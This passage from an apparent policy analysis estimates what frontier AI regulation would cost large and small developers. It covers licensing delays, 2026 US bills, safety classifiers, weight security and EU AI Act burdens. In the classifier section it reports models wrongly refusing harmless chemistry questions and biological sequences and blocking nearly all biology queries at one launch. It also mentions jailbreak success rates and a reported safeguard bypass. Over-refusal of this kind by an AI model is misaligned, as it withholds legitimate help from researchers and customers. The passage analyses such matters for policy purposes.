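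AI reviews would be faster, but refusals would still lengthen the average wait. Suppose one in five first applications fails and a second attempt takes another 90 days. The expected wait is then 45 + 0.2 × 90 = 63 days, which costs the large firm $420 million and the start-up $21 million. This average is misleading for the start-up because it has a one-in-five chance of waiting 135 days. That would leave it with $15 million, enough to operate for six weeks.

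The purpose of the regime is to refuse dangerous models, so an estimate of what refusals cost society should include only the mistaken ones. The developer bears the cost of correct refusals too.

Discretion makes the wait harder to predict, and a company with little cash has to plan for the longest plausible one. If officials might take from 15 to 75 days, the start-up needs to hold back $25 million, even if the average wait is still 45 days, which costs $15 million. It can't spend the other $10 million on computing until officials decide.

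What happens if the regulator does not respond is worth checking in any bill. Under the 1938 law that introduced drug approval, a company could generally start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962, Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and required the agency to approve each drug explicitly. Requiring explicit approval lets a slow regulator delay a product without ever refusing it, so developers lose the known maximum wait that the earlier kind of rule gave them.

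Even a voluntary review system can be unpredictable. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models before release. In August, five Democratic senators demanded answers about the government's handling of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque. The senators are political opponents of the administration, but if their description is accurate, developers can't estimate their chance of passing because they don't know the standard.

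### Fees, waivers and experience

The FDA charged about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025 to review a new drug application with clinical data. It waives that fee for a company's first application if the company has fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and no approved drug on the market. The standard fee for the highest-risk medical devices was about $541,000. Companies with sales of up to $100 million paid a quarter of that, and those with sales of up to $30 million paid nothing for their first application.

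An AI regulator could copy these waivers without the headcount test, which a rich laboratory with few staff could pass, as it can in the EU. Other applicants could easily cover the cost of the waivers. *Certified Safe* notes that fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024, and suggests using similar fees to subsidise small and new AI firms. Suppose a regulator costs $60 million a year and handles 12 applications, so each applicant would pay $5 million. If two newcomers pay nothing, the other ten pay $6 million each. The extra $1 million is about 0.002% of the large firm's annual revenue.

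However, the waiver would save the start-up only $5 million, while a 45-day wait would use up $15 million. Experience could widen the gap between the large firm and the start-up, because *Certified Safe* predicts that firms that apply often will get faster approvals and need less evidence. If regular applicants waited 30 days and newcomers 60, the large firm would forgo $200 million, or 0.4% of its revenue, and the start-up would use up a third of its cash. The proposal recommends subsidies and closer attention from the regulator, and it calls the burden on small firms a "shallow challenge" because it is so easy to relieve. That seems too optimistic, because a subsidy that covered the start-up's 45-day wait would have to be three times the fee and would not shorten the delay.

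In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring out a new type of high-risk medical device spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in approval than later entrants. Approval took less time once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to be first, which fits the idea that they could not afford the cost of a longer wait.

If AI approval worked the same way, the leading laboratories would have the slowest reviews, and a start-up a year behind them would benefit from applying after the regulator had worked out what to ask for. But Stern compares the order in which companies entered a product category, not how many applications they had made before. A start-up could therefore gain from following others and lose from being a first-time applicant, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Publishing the requirements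 early would help in either case.

The drug industry also has a market price for faster review. The FDA rewards companies that develop treatments for certain neglected or rare diseases with a voucher they can use or sell, which cuts the target review time for another drug from ten months to six. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015, and many later ones sold for around $100 million, more than 20 times the application fee. An AI regulator could give similar vouchers to newcomers, but they would be tempted to sell them to large companies, which would then get the faster review.

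Reviews tend to get faster over time. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, mainly because the agency and the companies gained experience. User fees, which began in 1992, probably explain much of the drop too, since they paid for more reviewers and came with deadlines. Even 11 months would be far too long for a frontier model. The large firm in the example would forgo $2.2 billion, or 4.6% of its annual revenue, and the start-up would run out of money after six months. The 11 months also exclude clinical trials, which can take a decade.

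### Are the applicants few and rich?

Tom Wheeler's *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024) responds to a call by OpenAI's Sam Altman for an agency to license large models. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million radio spectrum licences. He calls a licence an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". In his experience, spectrum licences kept out everyone not chosen and created near-monopolies, whose holders used their economic power to win political power and gradually shed the public duties attached to their licences.

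Radio licensing is an imperfect comparison because an AI regulator could approve every model that met its standard. A radio regulator can give a frequency to only one company in each place, since two stations using it would interfere with each other. Wheeler also notes that AI models are not scarce like the airwaves, but he uses the point to argue that freely available models would make licensing impractical. His account of what happened after radio licensing began applies better to AI, because a company whose business depends on official permission has a strong reason to win over the officials who grant it.

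Supporters of approval reply that frontier applicants are few and rich. *Certified Safe* predicted in 2024 that a single frontier model could cost $1 billion to train by 2027, which only a handful of firms could pay. With so few projects, the regulator could also review each one closely and still decide quickly. This is a good answer on fees, because a company that can raise $1 billion can afford a $5 million application. It could probably also tolerate a 45-day wait.

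But the reply is true only while dangerous models stay expensive to train. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that a model as capable as one at the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. Covering such models would therefore bring in many applicants who aren't rich. The proposal calls the choice of threshold a "deep challenge" and suggests tiers, with full certification only for the largest projects.

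Pre-release approval can delay a model's release. *Certified Safe* concedes that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year and that the acceptable amount of delay "may be quite small". A rich newcomer can pay its staff during a 45-day delay, but the delay may still let an incumbent release a model first.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce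 secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

A power to block releases costs firms far less than a licensing requirement if officials seldom use it. Suppose they block one release in 50, for six months each time. The expected cost to the large firm is 0.02 × 6 × $200 million = $24 million per release, compared with $300 million for a universal 45-day wait. The start-up has a 2% chance of a block that would use up all its cash. The right to go to court would help it little, since it could easily run out of money before the case ended.

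The standard for blocking a model's release matters as much as the power to block it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential Anthropic draft would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a high threshold should make blocks rarer and easier to predict, although officials would still have to forecast the harm.

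The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Senator Warner's July bill would instead require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency their weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The minimum fine would hardly deter the large firm, whose new model brings in an extra $6.7 million a day, so deterrence depends on how far above the minimum the government sets the fine.

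The text from Senator Warner's office defines a frontier model by its ability, as it is or after modification, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, health or safety, with no compute or revenue threshold. This would cover a small company with one dangerous model, which closes a gap in the state laws, but a company with a harmless model might need a lawyer to determine that it isn't covered.

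On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have given the government access to models 45 days before release. He needed unanimous consent, but Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A voluntary accord signed the same day has no legal force, so a developer can ignore it and still release its model.

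The table applies the example to each proposal. The costs are upper limits because they include all of the waiting time, even any that would overlap with the developer's own testing.

| Proposal | Before release, the developer must | Large firm | Start-up | Licensing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Get approval to train, then to release | $200 million per month of waiting | $10 million per month of waiting | Yes |
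| Senate draft | Take steps against catastrophic risks | No wait unless blocked | No wait unless blocked | No |
| Warner's July bill | Register and give access for 21 days | $140 million | $7 million | No |
| Warner's September bill | Give access for 45 days | $300 million | $15 million | No |
| Executive order and voluntary accord | Nothing, by law | No wait if it declines | No wait if it declines | No |

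Only *Certified Safe* proposes licensing, because only its scheme requires developers to get approval. Warner's bills could still delay developers as long as a licence would, so whether a proposal counts as licensing is a poor guide to how much it burdens them.

The Senate draft could still become a licensing bill. Its sponsors have published no text, and Stan describes the main dispute as being over who runs the safety tests. Rozen reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants national laboratories to test the most powerful models. If the final bill barred developers from releasing a model until a laboratory had passed it, the relevant cost would be the full wait for approval rather than the small chance that the release would be blocked.

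## Estimating the cost of prescriptive safety rules

A rule that names a specific safeguard leaves officials less to decide than a permit does, and assessors know which safeguard to price. The costs of securing model weights and of running classifiers that screen for dangerous requests are easier to estimate than the cost of S.B. 1047's shutdown duty, because leading developers already do both.

### The four parts of the cost

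A developer has to buy or build the safeguard, operate it, prove that it conforms to the rule, and replace it when the rule or the technology changes. Ignoring interest,

annual cost = B/L + O + P

where B is the cost of buying or building the safeguard, L is the number of years it lasts before replacement, O is the yearly operating cost and P is the yearly cost of proof. L is easy to overlook. A $6 million safeguard costs $2 million a year if it lasts three years, but $6 million a year if officials rewrite the rule every year.

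The same formula applies to a performance standard, which specifies only the required result. B and O should then be lower, because the developer can switch whenever a cheaper method appears. But P is usually higher, because the developer has to show that its own design works, while a prescriptive rule only requires it to show that it installed the specified design.

### Screening for dangerous requests

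A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's first version, from 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to compute costs, while the version that followed a year later adds about 1%.

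The saving came from checking most traffic with very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces as it writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Testers also found fewer serious vulnerabilities in the new system, 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the older design.

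The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with an increase of 0.38 percentage points for the first version, but Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than the new design.

The next table applies both compute figures to three developers from earlier sections. It assumes each developer spends 40% of its revenue on inference, the computing that answers users' requests. The fixed cost of $4.9 million a year covers ten engineers at AVERI's figure of $464,000 each and the 1,736 hours of red-teaming that Cunningham and colleagues report, at $150 an hour.

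| Developer's revenue | Inference spending | Classifier compute at 1% | Burden share at 1% | Burden share at 23.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $80 million | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| $510 million | $204 million | $2 million | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| $30 million | $12 million | $0.12 million | 17% | 26% |

Cheaper classifiers lower costs for everyone but widen the relative gap between the large company and the start-up. If classifiers add 23.7% to the cost of running a model, most of the large company's compliance cost scales with use, and the start-up's burden share is less than three times as high. If they add 1%, most of the start-up's cost is fixed, and its share is about 40 times as high as the large company's. The 1% figure is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. For a developer whose model costs a fifth as much to run, the same classifiers would add about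 5%.

Wrongful refusals cost revenue rather than compute. If each refused query loses an average query's revenue, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% costs the large company $10 million a year. But averages can badly mislead a firm with specialist customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in a standard chemistry test but 26% in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally did better, so a company that can afford more compute may also lose fewer customers. In a biosecurity test reported in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of harmless biological sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%.

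A more precise safety classifier also takes longer to build. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and redirected them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By August, retraining had cut the redirections by about 85%. A rule that capped wrongful refusals from the first day could have forced Anthropic to wait, and the assessor would then have to add the cost of the delay.

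Safeguards against cyberattacks have also taken staff time and reduced model performance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. A later classifier blocked a newly reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's figures that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards lower its score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic also runs a programme that verifies security professionals so that they face fewer blocks, which adds the work of processing applications.

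### Buying a classifier

A small firm can avoid most of the fixed cost by using someone else's classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes open-weight classifiers, the smallest of which has 0.8 billion parameters and can check every request. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models in use, cites Google Cloud's configurable safety filters. If the start-up in the table assigned half of one engineer's time to an open classifier and spent 5% of its inference budget running it, the cost would be about $830,000 a year, or 2.8% of revenue instead of 17%.

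The bought classifier may be less precise. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that the model flagged 11.6% of safe requests in its developers' test set. This rate isn't comparable with the 0.05% of ordinary traffic, because a test set probably contains many more borderline cases. Still, a firm should try a classifier on its own customers' requests before relying on it. It should also check that the filter covers the dangers named in the rule, since a filter for hate speech won't catch requests about nerve agents.

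Whether developers can buy a safety filter or must build their own depends on how the rule is worded. A probe needs the model's internal activations, so an outside filter that reads only text can't use one. A rule that required probes would therefore force every developer to train its own, even though probes cost almost nothing to run.

### Protecting model weights

Security rules need to specify a level of protection, because protecting against a careless employee costs far less than protecting against a foreign intelligence service. Researchers at RAND proposed five levels in 2024. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

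Few security costs are public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model) among its protections for GPT-6 Astra, but gives no cost for either. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are therefore invented, except for the cost of staff. They are for a company that has ordinary business security and must reach something like level 3. Keeping one person on watch day and night takes about five employees, so keeping two on watch takes about ten, which costs $4.6 million a year at AVERI's rate.

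| Item | Set-up | Each year | What it scales with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated servers and encryption | 6.0 | 1.0 | Number of sites |
| Monitoring day and night | 0.5 | 4.6 | Mostly fixed |
| Staff screening and access reviews | 0.3 | 0.9 | Number of staff |
| Attack tests and certification | 0.5 | 1.0 | Mostly fixed |
| Total | 7.3 | 7.5 | |

With a three-year life, this comes to $9.9 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for the $20 billion company, 1.9% for the $510 million company and 33% for the start-up. If the standard changed every year, the annual cost would be $14.8 million. AI tools might reduce monitoring costs but not the cost of guarding a building.

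The table leaves out the cost of slower research. If tighter access wastes 2% of researchers' time, a company with 1,000 researchers at $464,000 each loses $9.3 million a year, almost as much as all the costs in the table combined. A laboratory with 50 researchers loses $464,000. This is the only large security cost that clearly grows with the developer's size.

A cloud provider can supply guarded buildings, encrypted storage, isolated hardware and much of the monitoring. If it charges $1 million a year for the servers and $1.5 million for the monitoring, the start-up's total falls to about $4.7 million, which is still 16% of its revenue. The firm itself has to decide which employees can access the weights, and no provider can stop an authorised researcher from misusing a password. The saving depends on whether the regulator accepts the provider's certificate. If every customer has to prove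 that the same building is secure, small firms pay for work that someone has already done.

### Specifying the means or the result

If a legislature had copied the best available design into law in early 2025 and required separate classifiers for requests and answers, the large company would now spend about $1.9 billion a year on classifier compute instead of $80 million, and its protection would be weaker. The 2026 design is also unlikely to be the last. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., October 2026) describes having Claude assess each conversation just after responding, which takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in memory. This method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate. It supplements the blocking classifiers, but a developer would get no credit for using it under a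 rule that specified the January design.

A small firm might nevertheless prefer the old design. An engineer can read a rule that names a safeguard and install it, while a result standard may require lawyers, experiments and an argument with the regulator. Suppose the named design saves a firm $1.5 million a year in proving compliance but raises its compute overhead from 1% to 23.7%. The saving equals the added compute cost when the firm spends $6.6 million a year on inference. A firm that spends $3 million is about $800,000 a year better off with the named design. The start-up in the table, which spends $12 million, is $1.2 million worse off, and the large company loses $1.8 billion.

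A legislature can accommodate both small and large firms by requiring a result and publishing one method that officials will accept as sufficient. Small firms can then use the published method, while large firms can prove that their own methods work equally well. Officials still have to keep the published method up to date, but if they fall behind, no developer has to use it.

Rules that set a required result work better for classifiers than for weight security, because the result has to be measurable. Testers can attack a classifier thousands of times and count the failures. But a year without a theft is weak evidence that a laboratory could withstand a determined intelligence service, so a security rule may have to specify at least some of the controls.

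### The nuclear premium

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* uses nuclear power to illustrate how expensive regulation can become. It cites a "nuclear premium" of 23% for concrete and 41% for steel, which is the extra cost of meeting strict quality requirements.

Both figures come from *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017), an Idaho National Laboratory report. Dawson and Sabharwall took the quantities of material in a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor from a 1974 study, applied 2007 prices and installation times, and calculated what the same materials would cost at ordinary quality. Per kilowatt of capacity, the premium over ordinary quality was $14.88 of the $63.82 cost of concrete and $59.06 of the $143.61 cost of structural steel. The percentages are shares of the total cost of each material; as markups on ordinary construction,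 they would be 30% and 70%.

Other figures measure different things. Wald, in the *Breakthrough Journal*, says nuclear concrete costs nearly 50% more per cubic metre than ordinary concrete. The premium across a whole plant is lower because only safety-related parts need that grade. Cadwallader (2011), in *Preliminary Cost Information for Nuclear Components*, says nuclear-grade steels typically cost up to ten times as much as ordinary industrial ones. The extra cost pays partly for better alloys and partly for proof of quality, including test reports that accompany the metal from the foundry to the finished component.

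The 23% and 41% premiums are weaker evidence of a high total cost of regulation than they appear. Together they come to about $74 per kilowatt, or 1.5% of the cost of a whole plant if we assume a round $5,000 per kilowatt. Quality rules for pumps and other equipment, and the delays that rules cause, could cost much more, but these percentages don't measure them. The percentages also don't show that the requirements are wasteful. Dawson and Sabharwall call for a cost-benefit analysis of the premium and want it reduced only if nobody can justify it.

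The analogy with AI is strongest for the cost of proving compliance. A developer that had to document every server and software update as thoroughly as a steel beam could easily spend more on records than on security. The analogy is weaker for materials, because a utility pays the premium on every tonne, while a developer can copy a trained classifier for nothing. AI safeguards also become obsolete much faster than concrete does. For frontier AI, the greater danger is probably a short L, or a rule that keeps an expensive design in use after a cheaper one has replaced it elsewhere.

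### When specific rules become worth having

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start mainly with high-level principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules over time. Their reasons include that safety practices are immature, risks change quickly and regulators know less than developers do. They accept that some requirements could be specific from the start.

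A specific rule becomes worth its cost once developers have settled on a method that works. The required safeguard then lasts longer, officials are less likely to choose a bad one, and the savings on interpretation and enforcement recur every year. By that test, 2025 was too early to specify how a classifier should work. Requiring developers to encrypt stored weights would be much less risky, since encryption is old and well understood.

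Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if any of their assumptions fails. The assumption about uncertainty is reasonable for a company with $20 billion in revenue but doubtful for a start-up with $30 million. As computing gets cheaper and smaller developers cross the coverage thresholds, the case for clear rules grows stronger, even if the technology is still changing.

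### Spotting a bad estimate

An assessor can easily overstate the cost of a rule by counting safeguards that developers already run. *Exstill* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described screening their production traffic. An estimate that a screening mandate would cost the large company $1.9 billion a year, based on the 2025 overhead, assumes that the company screens nothing today. If it already runs a system with 1% overhead that satisfies the rule, and would have kept it anyway, the rule adds only the cost of proving compliance, perhaps $1 million.

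An estimate of $1 million can be just as wrong if the rule names the current design. Suppose a system that costs half as much appears after two years, and the legislature takes another three to amend the law. The large company would spend an unnecessary $40 million a year on compute for those three years, or $120 million. An assessor who projects the same low cost for every year, without allowing for replacement, would omit this expense.

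## Comparing the burden on large and small developers

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, made an early attempt to work out burden shares for large AI models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were the strictest version then under negotiation.

### The Future Society's calculation

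The table gives the cost of compliance for one model, in euros, at three levels of training compute.

| Training compute | Internal evaluations | Outside evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 363,000 | 101,000 | 360,000 | 824,000 | 60.7 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 483,000 | 138,000 | 360,000 | 981,000 | 234.5 million | 0.42% |
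| 10^26 FLOP | 644,000 | 410,000 | 360,000 | 1.41 million | 1.99 billion | 0.07% |

Between the smallest model and the largest, the compliance cost rises 1.7 times and the investment rises 33 times. The smaller model therefore bears about 19 times the share (33 divided by 1.7). But that share is still small. (The 1.34% counts compliance as part of the investment; without it, the figure is 1.36%.)

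The internal evaluations at 10^24 FLOP take five extra employees three months. Three are lawyers or operations staff paid €200,000 a year and two are researchers paid about €425,000, both San Francisco salaries. The work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. Outside evaluators charge $3,000 a day. The chance that the developer fails and has to pay for a second evaluation is 10% at 10^24 FLOP and 90% at 10^26. Documentation and quality management cost the same for every model.

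Some of these choices raise the estimate, such as using San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones. Others lower it. The Future Society left out the red-teaming that companies already did, which is right for an incremental cost, but it also left out the cost of fixing whatever the evaluators find and of any delay. It also had a stake in the result, because it wanted stricter binding rules for models of 10^24 FLOP than negotiators were then considering, and it cited these low shares to argue that such rules would not hinder innovation.

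There is more reason to doubt the investment figures than the compliance costs. The table uses the same staff budget for every model, €41.4 million, which is half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. At 10^24 FLOP, that budget makes up 68% of the investment. A start-up that spent a quarter as much on staff would invest about €30 million in total, and its compliance costs would be 2.8% of that investment, double the share in the table.

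The 10^24 row also describes a small model, whose developer may be a large company. In December 2023, the six developers with models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP included Google, Microsoft and Baidu. For these three companies, €824,000 was a trivial sum, whatever its share of the model's budget.

### The same costs against newer figures

The investment figures assume that the developer buys all its chips for a single model. Most developers rent chips or use them for several models, so their cost per model is lower. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train, counting either the rental price of the chips or the part of their useful life that the training used up. The Future Society's figure for compliance costs at 10^26 FLOP, about $1.53 million at the exchange rate it used, is 0.31% of that amount, more than four times the original 0.07%.

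Even 0.31% somewhat understates the burden at 10^26 FLOP, because it is based on Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At the same price per operation, a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would cost $98 million. Adding the original staff budget brings the investment to about $143 million and the compliance share to 1.1%. The same method gives 1.9% for the 10^24 model, which is less than twice the larger model's share, compared with 19 times in the original table. That larger gap came mostly from counting the full price of the chips in each model's cost.

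Large and small developers may still bear quite different burdens, because their total budgets differ far more than their staff costs do in this calculation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' yearly spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

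| Developer | R&D computing in a year | Cost of compliance for one model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | $1.53 million (10^26 FLOP) | 0.03% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | $1.06 million (10^25 FLOP) | 0.49% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $1.06 million (10^25 FLOP) | 0.75% |

The compute levels in the third column are assumptions, and all three companies release more than one model a year. But the smaller companies' shares are 16 and 25 times OpenAI's, so a gap of around 19 times is plausible for real companies, even though the original estimate was poorly supported. Yearly R&D spending is probably the better denominator for an assessor, since it includes the experiments behind each model.

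### What the final law changed

Negotiators dropped Article 28b in favour of the AI Act's two tiers. A developer at 10^24 FLOP, which is normally in the lower tier, therefore no longer needs the evaluations or the quality management system, which made up almost all of its €824,000 compliance cost. It still needs technical documentation, for which The Future Society used a European Commission estimate of €20,000 to €30,000, and a copyright policy, whose cost The Future Society did not estimate. At €30,000, the documentation is 0.05% of the developer's investment, compared with the original estimates of 0.42% for a developer at 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% for one at 10^26. The heaviest relative burden has moved from the smallest developer to the one that has just crossed the threshold.

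That developer may also face more work than the 0.42% implies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice goes far beyond current industry practice. If so, even a leading laboratory has to add to its safety practices, and a newcomer has to add much more.

The number of models above the threshold has also grown. The Future Society knew of two in 2023. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number at about 33 in July 2025 and contrasts it with the 5 to 15 providers that the Code was meant to cover. One provider can have several models, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The figure is also well above the roughly 18 that CSIS took from Epoch AI's tracking in 2026, probably because the two counts include different models. But either count undermines the 2023 assumption that only a few very rich companies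 would ever be affected.

Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The extra time does little for a frontier laboratory that retires its models within a year or so, but it could help a smaller company that is still selling an older one.

### Regulation at the average American firm

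Evidence from other industries also shows the burden peaking at mid-sized firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely they relate to regulation and combined the scores with wage data from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. Regulatory work made up 1.34% of the average firm's labour costs, or 3.33% on a broader definition that includes tax compliance.

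This 1.34% matches The Future Society's 1.34% only by coincidence. It is the cost of all regulation as a share of wages at an average American firm, while The Future Society's figure is the cost of one draft law as a share of investment in one hypothetical AI model. The two are easy to confuse because people cite both in arguments about AI rules; *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, for instance, quotes the wage figure. Applying the wage figure to The Future Society's staff budget of €41.4 million would give about €554,000, but that would not be an estimate of any cost under Article 28b.

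The more useful finding is that the share of wages spent on regulatory work rises with firm size up to around 500 employees, then falls. At its peak, the share is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The share is therefore about 25% higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, although people usually assume that red tape burdens small businesses more.

Trebbi and colleagues tested three explanations. Exemptions account for much of the rise in share as firms grow, because legislators excused the smallest firms from many rules. Fixed costs account for much of the fall among larger firms, which can hand the work to specialists. They found no evidence that inspectors treat firms of different sizes differently. The study can't show how the burden would compare across firms if all of them had to follow the same rule, as they would under a frontier AI law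 without a revenue threshold.

The estimate probably understates the burden on new firms, because it leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, as well as the cost of outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite, outside advisers make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. A ten-person company with no lawyer of its own would presumably pay outsiders to do much more of the work.

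The peak at 500 employees shouldn't be applied to AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's revenue at roughly $14 million per employee. At that rate, a 500-person company would have $7 billion in revenue, too much to count as mid-sized. Wages are also a poor measure of what an AI developer can afford when it spends most of its money on computing.

### Four regimes and three developers

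The next table compares the costs from earlier sections for three developers. The leading laboratory has $20 billion in revenue, releases four models a year and already does most of what the rules require. The mid-sized developer has $400 million in revenue, trains one model a year just above 10^25 FLOP and starts with no compliance practices. Its revenue is similar to that of the French developer Mistral, though Mistral surely has some of the practices already. Sharecast News (2026) reported in February that Mistral's revenue had passed $400 million a year. The start-up has $10 million in revenue, builds on other companies' models and is below every threshold.

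Each regime covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of revenue. Figures are yearly, with the share of revenue in brackets. "Measured" would mean that the figure came from a company's own records, "estimated" that someone calculated it from outside evidence, and "assumed" that it depends on at least one invented number.

| Regime | Leading laboratory | Mid-sized developer | Exempt start-up (indirect costs) |
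|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | $0.13 million (under 0.001%); assumed | $0.16 to $0.42 million (0.04% to 0.11%); estimated | $0.01 to $0.03 million (0.1% to 0.3%); assumed |
| Safety case | $3.7 million (0.02%); assumed | $5.7 million (1.4%); assumed | $0.06 million (0.6%); assumed |
| Licensing: evidence and fees | $23.7 million (0.1%); assumed | $10.7 million (2.7%); assumed | None; assumed |
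| Licensing: revenue lost in a 45-day wait | $125 million (0.6%); assumed | $2.5 million (0.6%); assumed | $0.06 million (0.6%); assumed |
| Prescriptive rules: classifiers and weight security | $2 million (0.01%); assumed | $16.4 million (4.1%); assumed | $0.03 million (0.3%); assumed |

None of the figures in the table was measured, and the only estimated one is based on hour counts that Rinehart got from chatbots. The table is therefore more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for quoting in a debate.

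Most of the difference between the leading laboratory's 0.01% of revenue and the mid-sized developer's 4.1% comes from what each company had done before the law took effect. The rest comes from fixed costs. The leading laboratory's $2 million for prescriptive rules covers only proof that its classifiers and security meet the standard. If it had neither, it would spend about $95 million, or 0.5% of revenue. A mid-sized developer that already screened its traffic and guarded its weights would spend a far smaller share of its revenue.

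The Future Society estimates that compliance for a 10^25 FLOP model costs about $1.06 million. That would be 0.3% of the mid-sized developer's revenue, compared with 1.4% for the safety case. The lower figure covers evaluations and documentation but not a full argument that the model is safe, and it assumes the company already does red-teaming. The cost of EU-style duties is probably somewhere between the two.

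The licensing rows assume a $5 million fee for each model and one delayed important release a year. Lost revenue is the same share for every company only because the example assumes that a new model raises each company's sales by 5%. That is doubtful for a company growing as fast as Mistral, whose yearly revenue rose from $20 million to over $400 million in twelve months. If a new model would raise sales by 50%, a 45-day wait costs the mid-sized developer $25 million, or 6% of its revenue, and delay becomes its largest cost in the table.

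Revenue of $20 billion is now low for a leading laboratory. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that pace, a fixed cost would be less than a third of the share of revenue shown, and the gap between the leaders and everyone else would be wider.

None of these shares is obviously ruinous for the mid-sized developer, and judging whether they would deter market entry requires separate evidence. But they don't fit the claim that a compute threshold alone confines the burden to firms that barely notice it.

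### Costs that reach exempt companies

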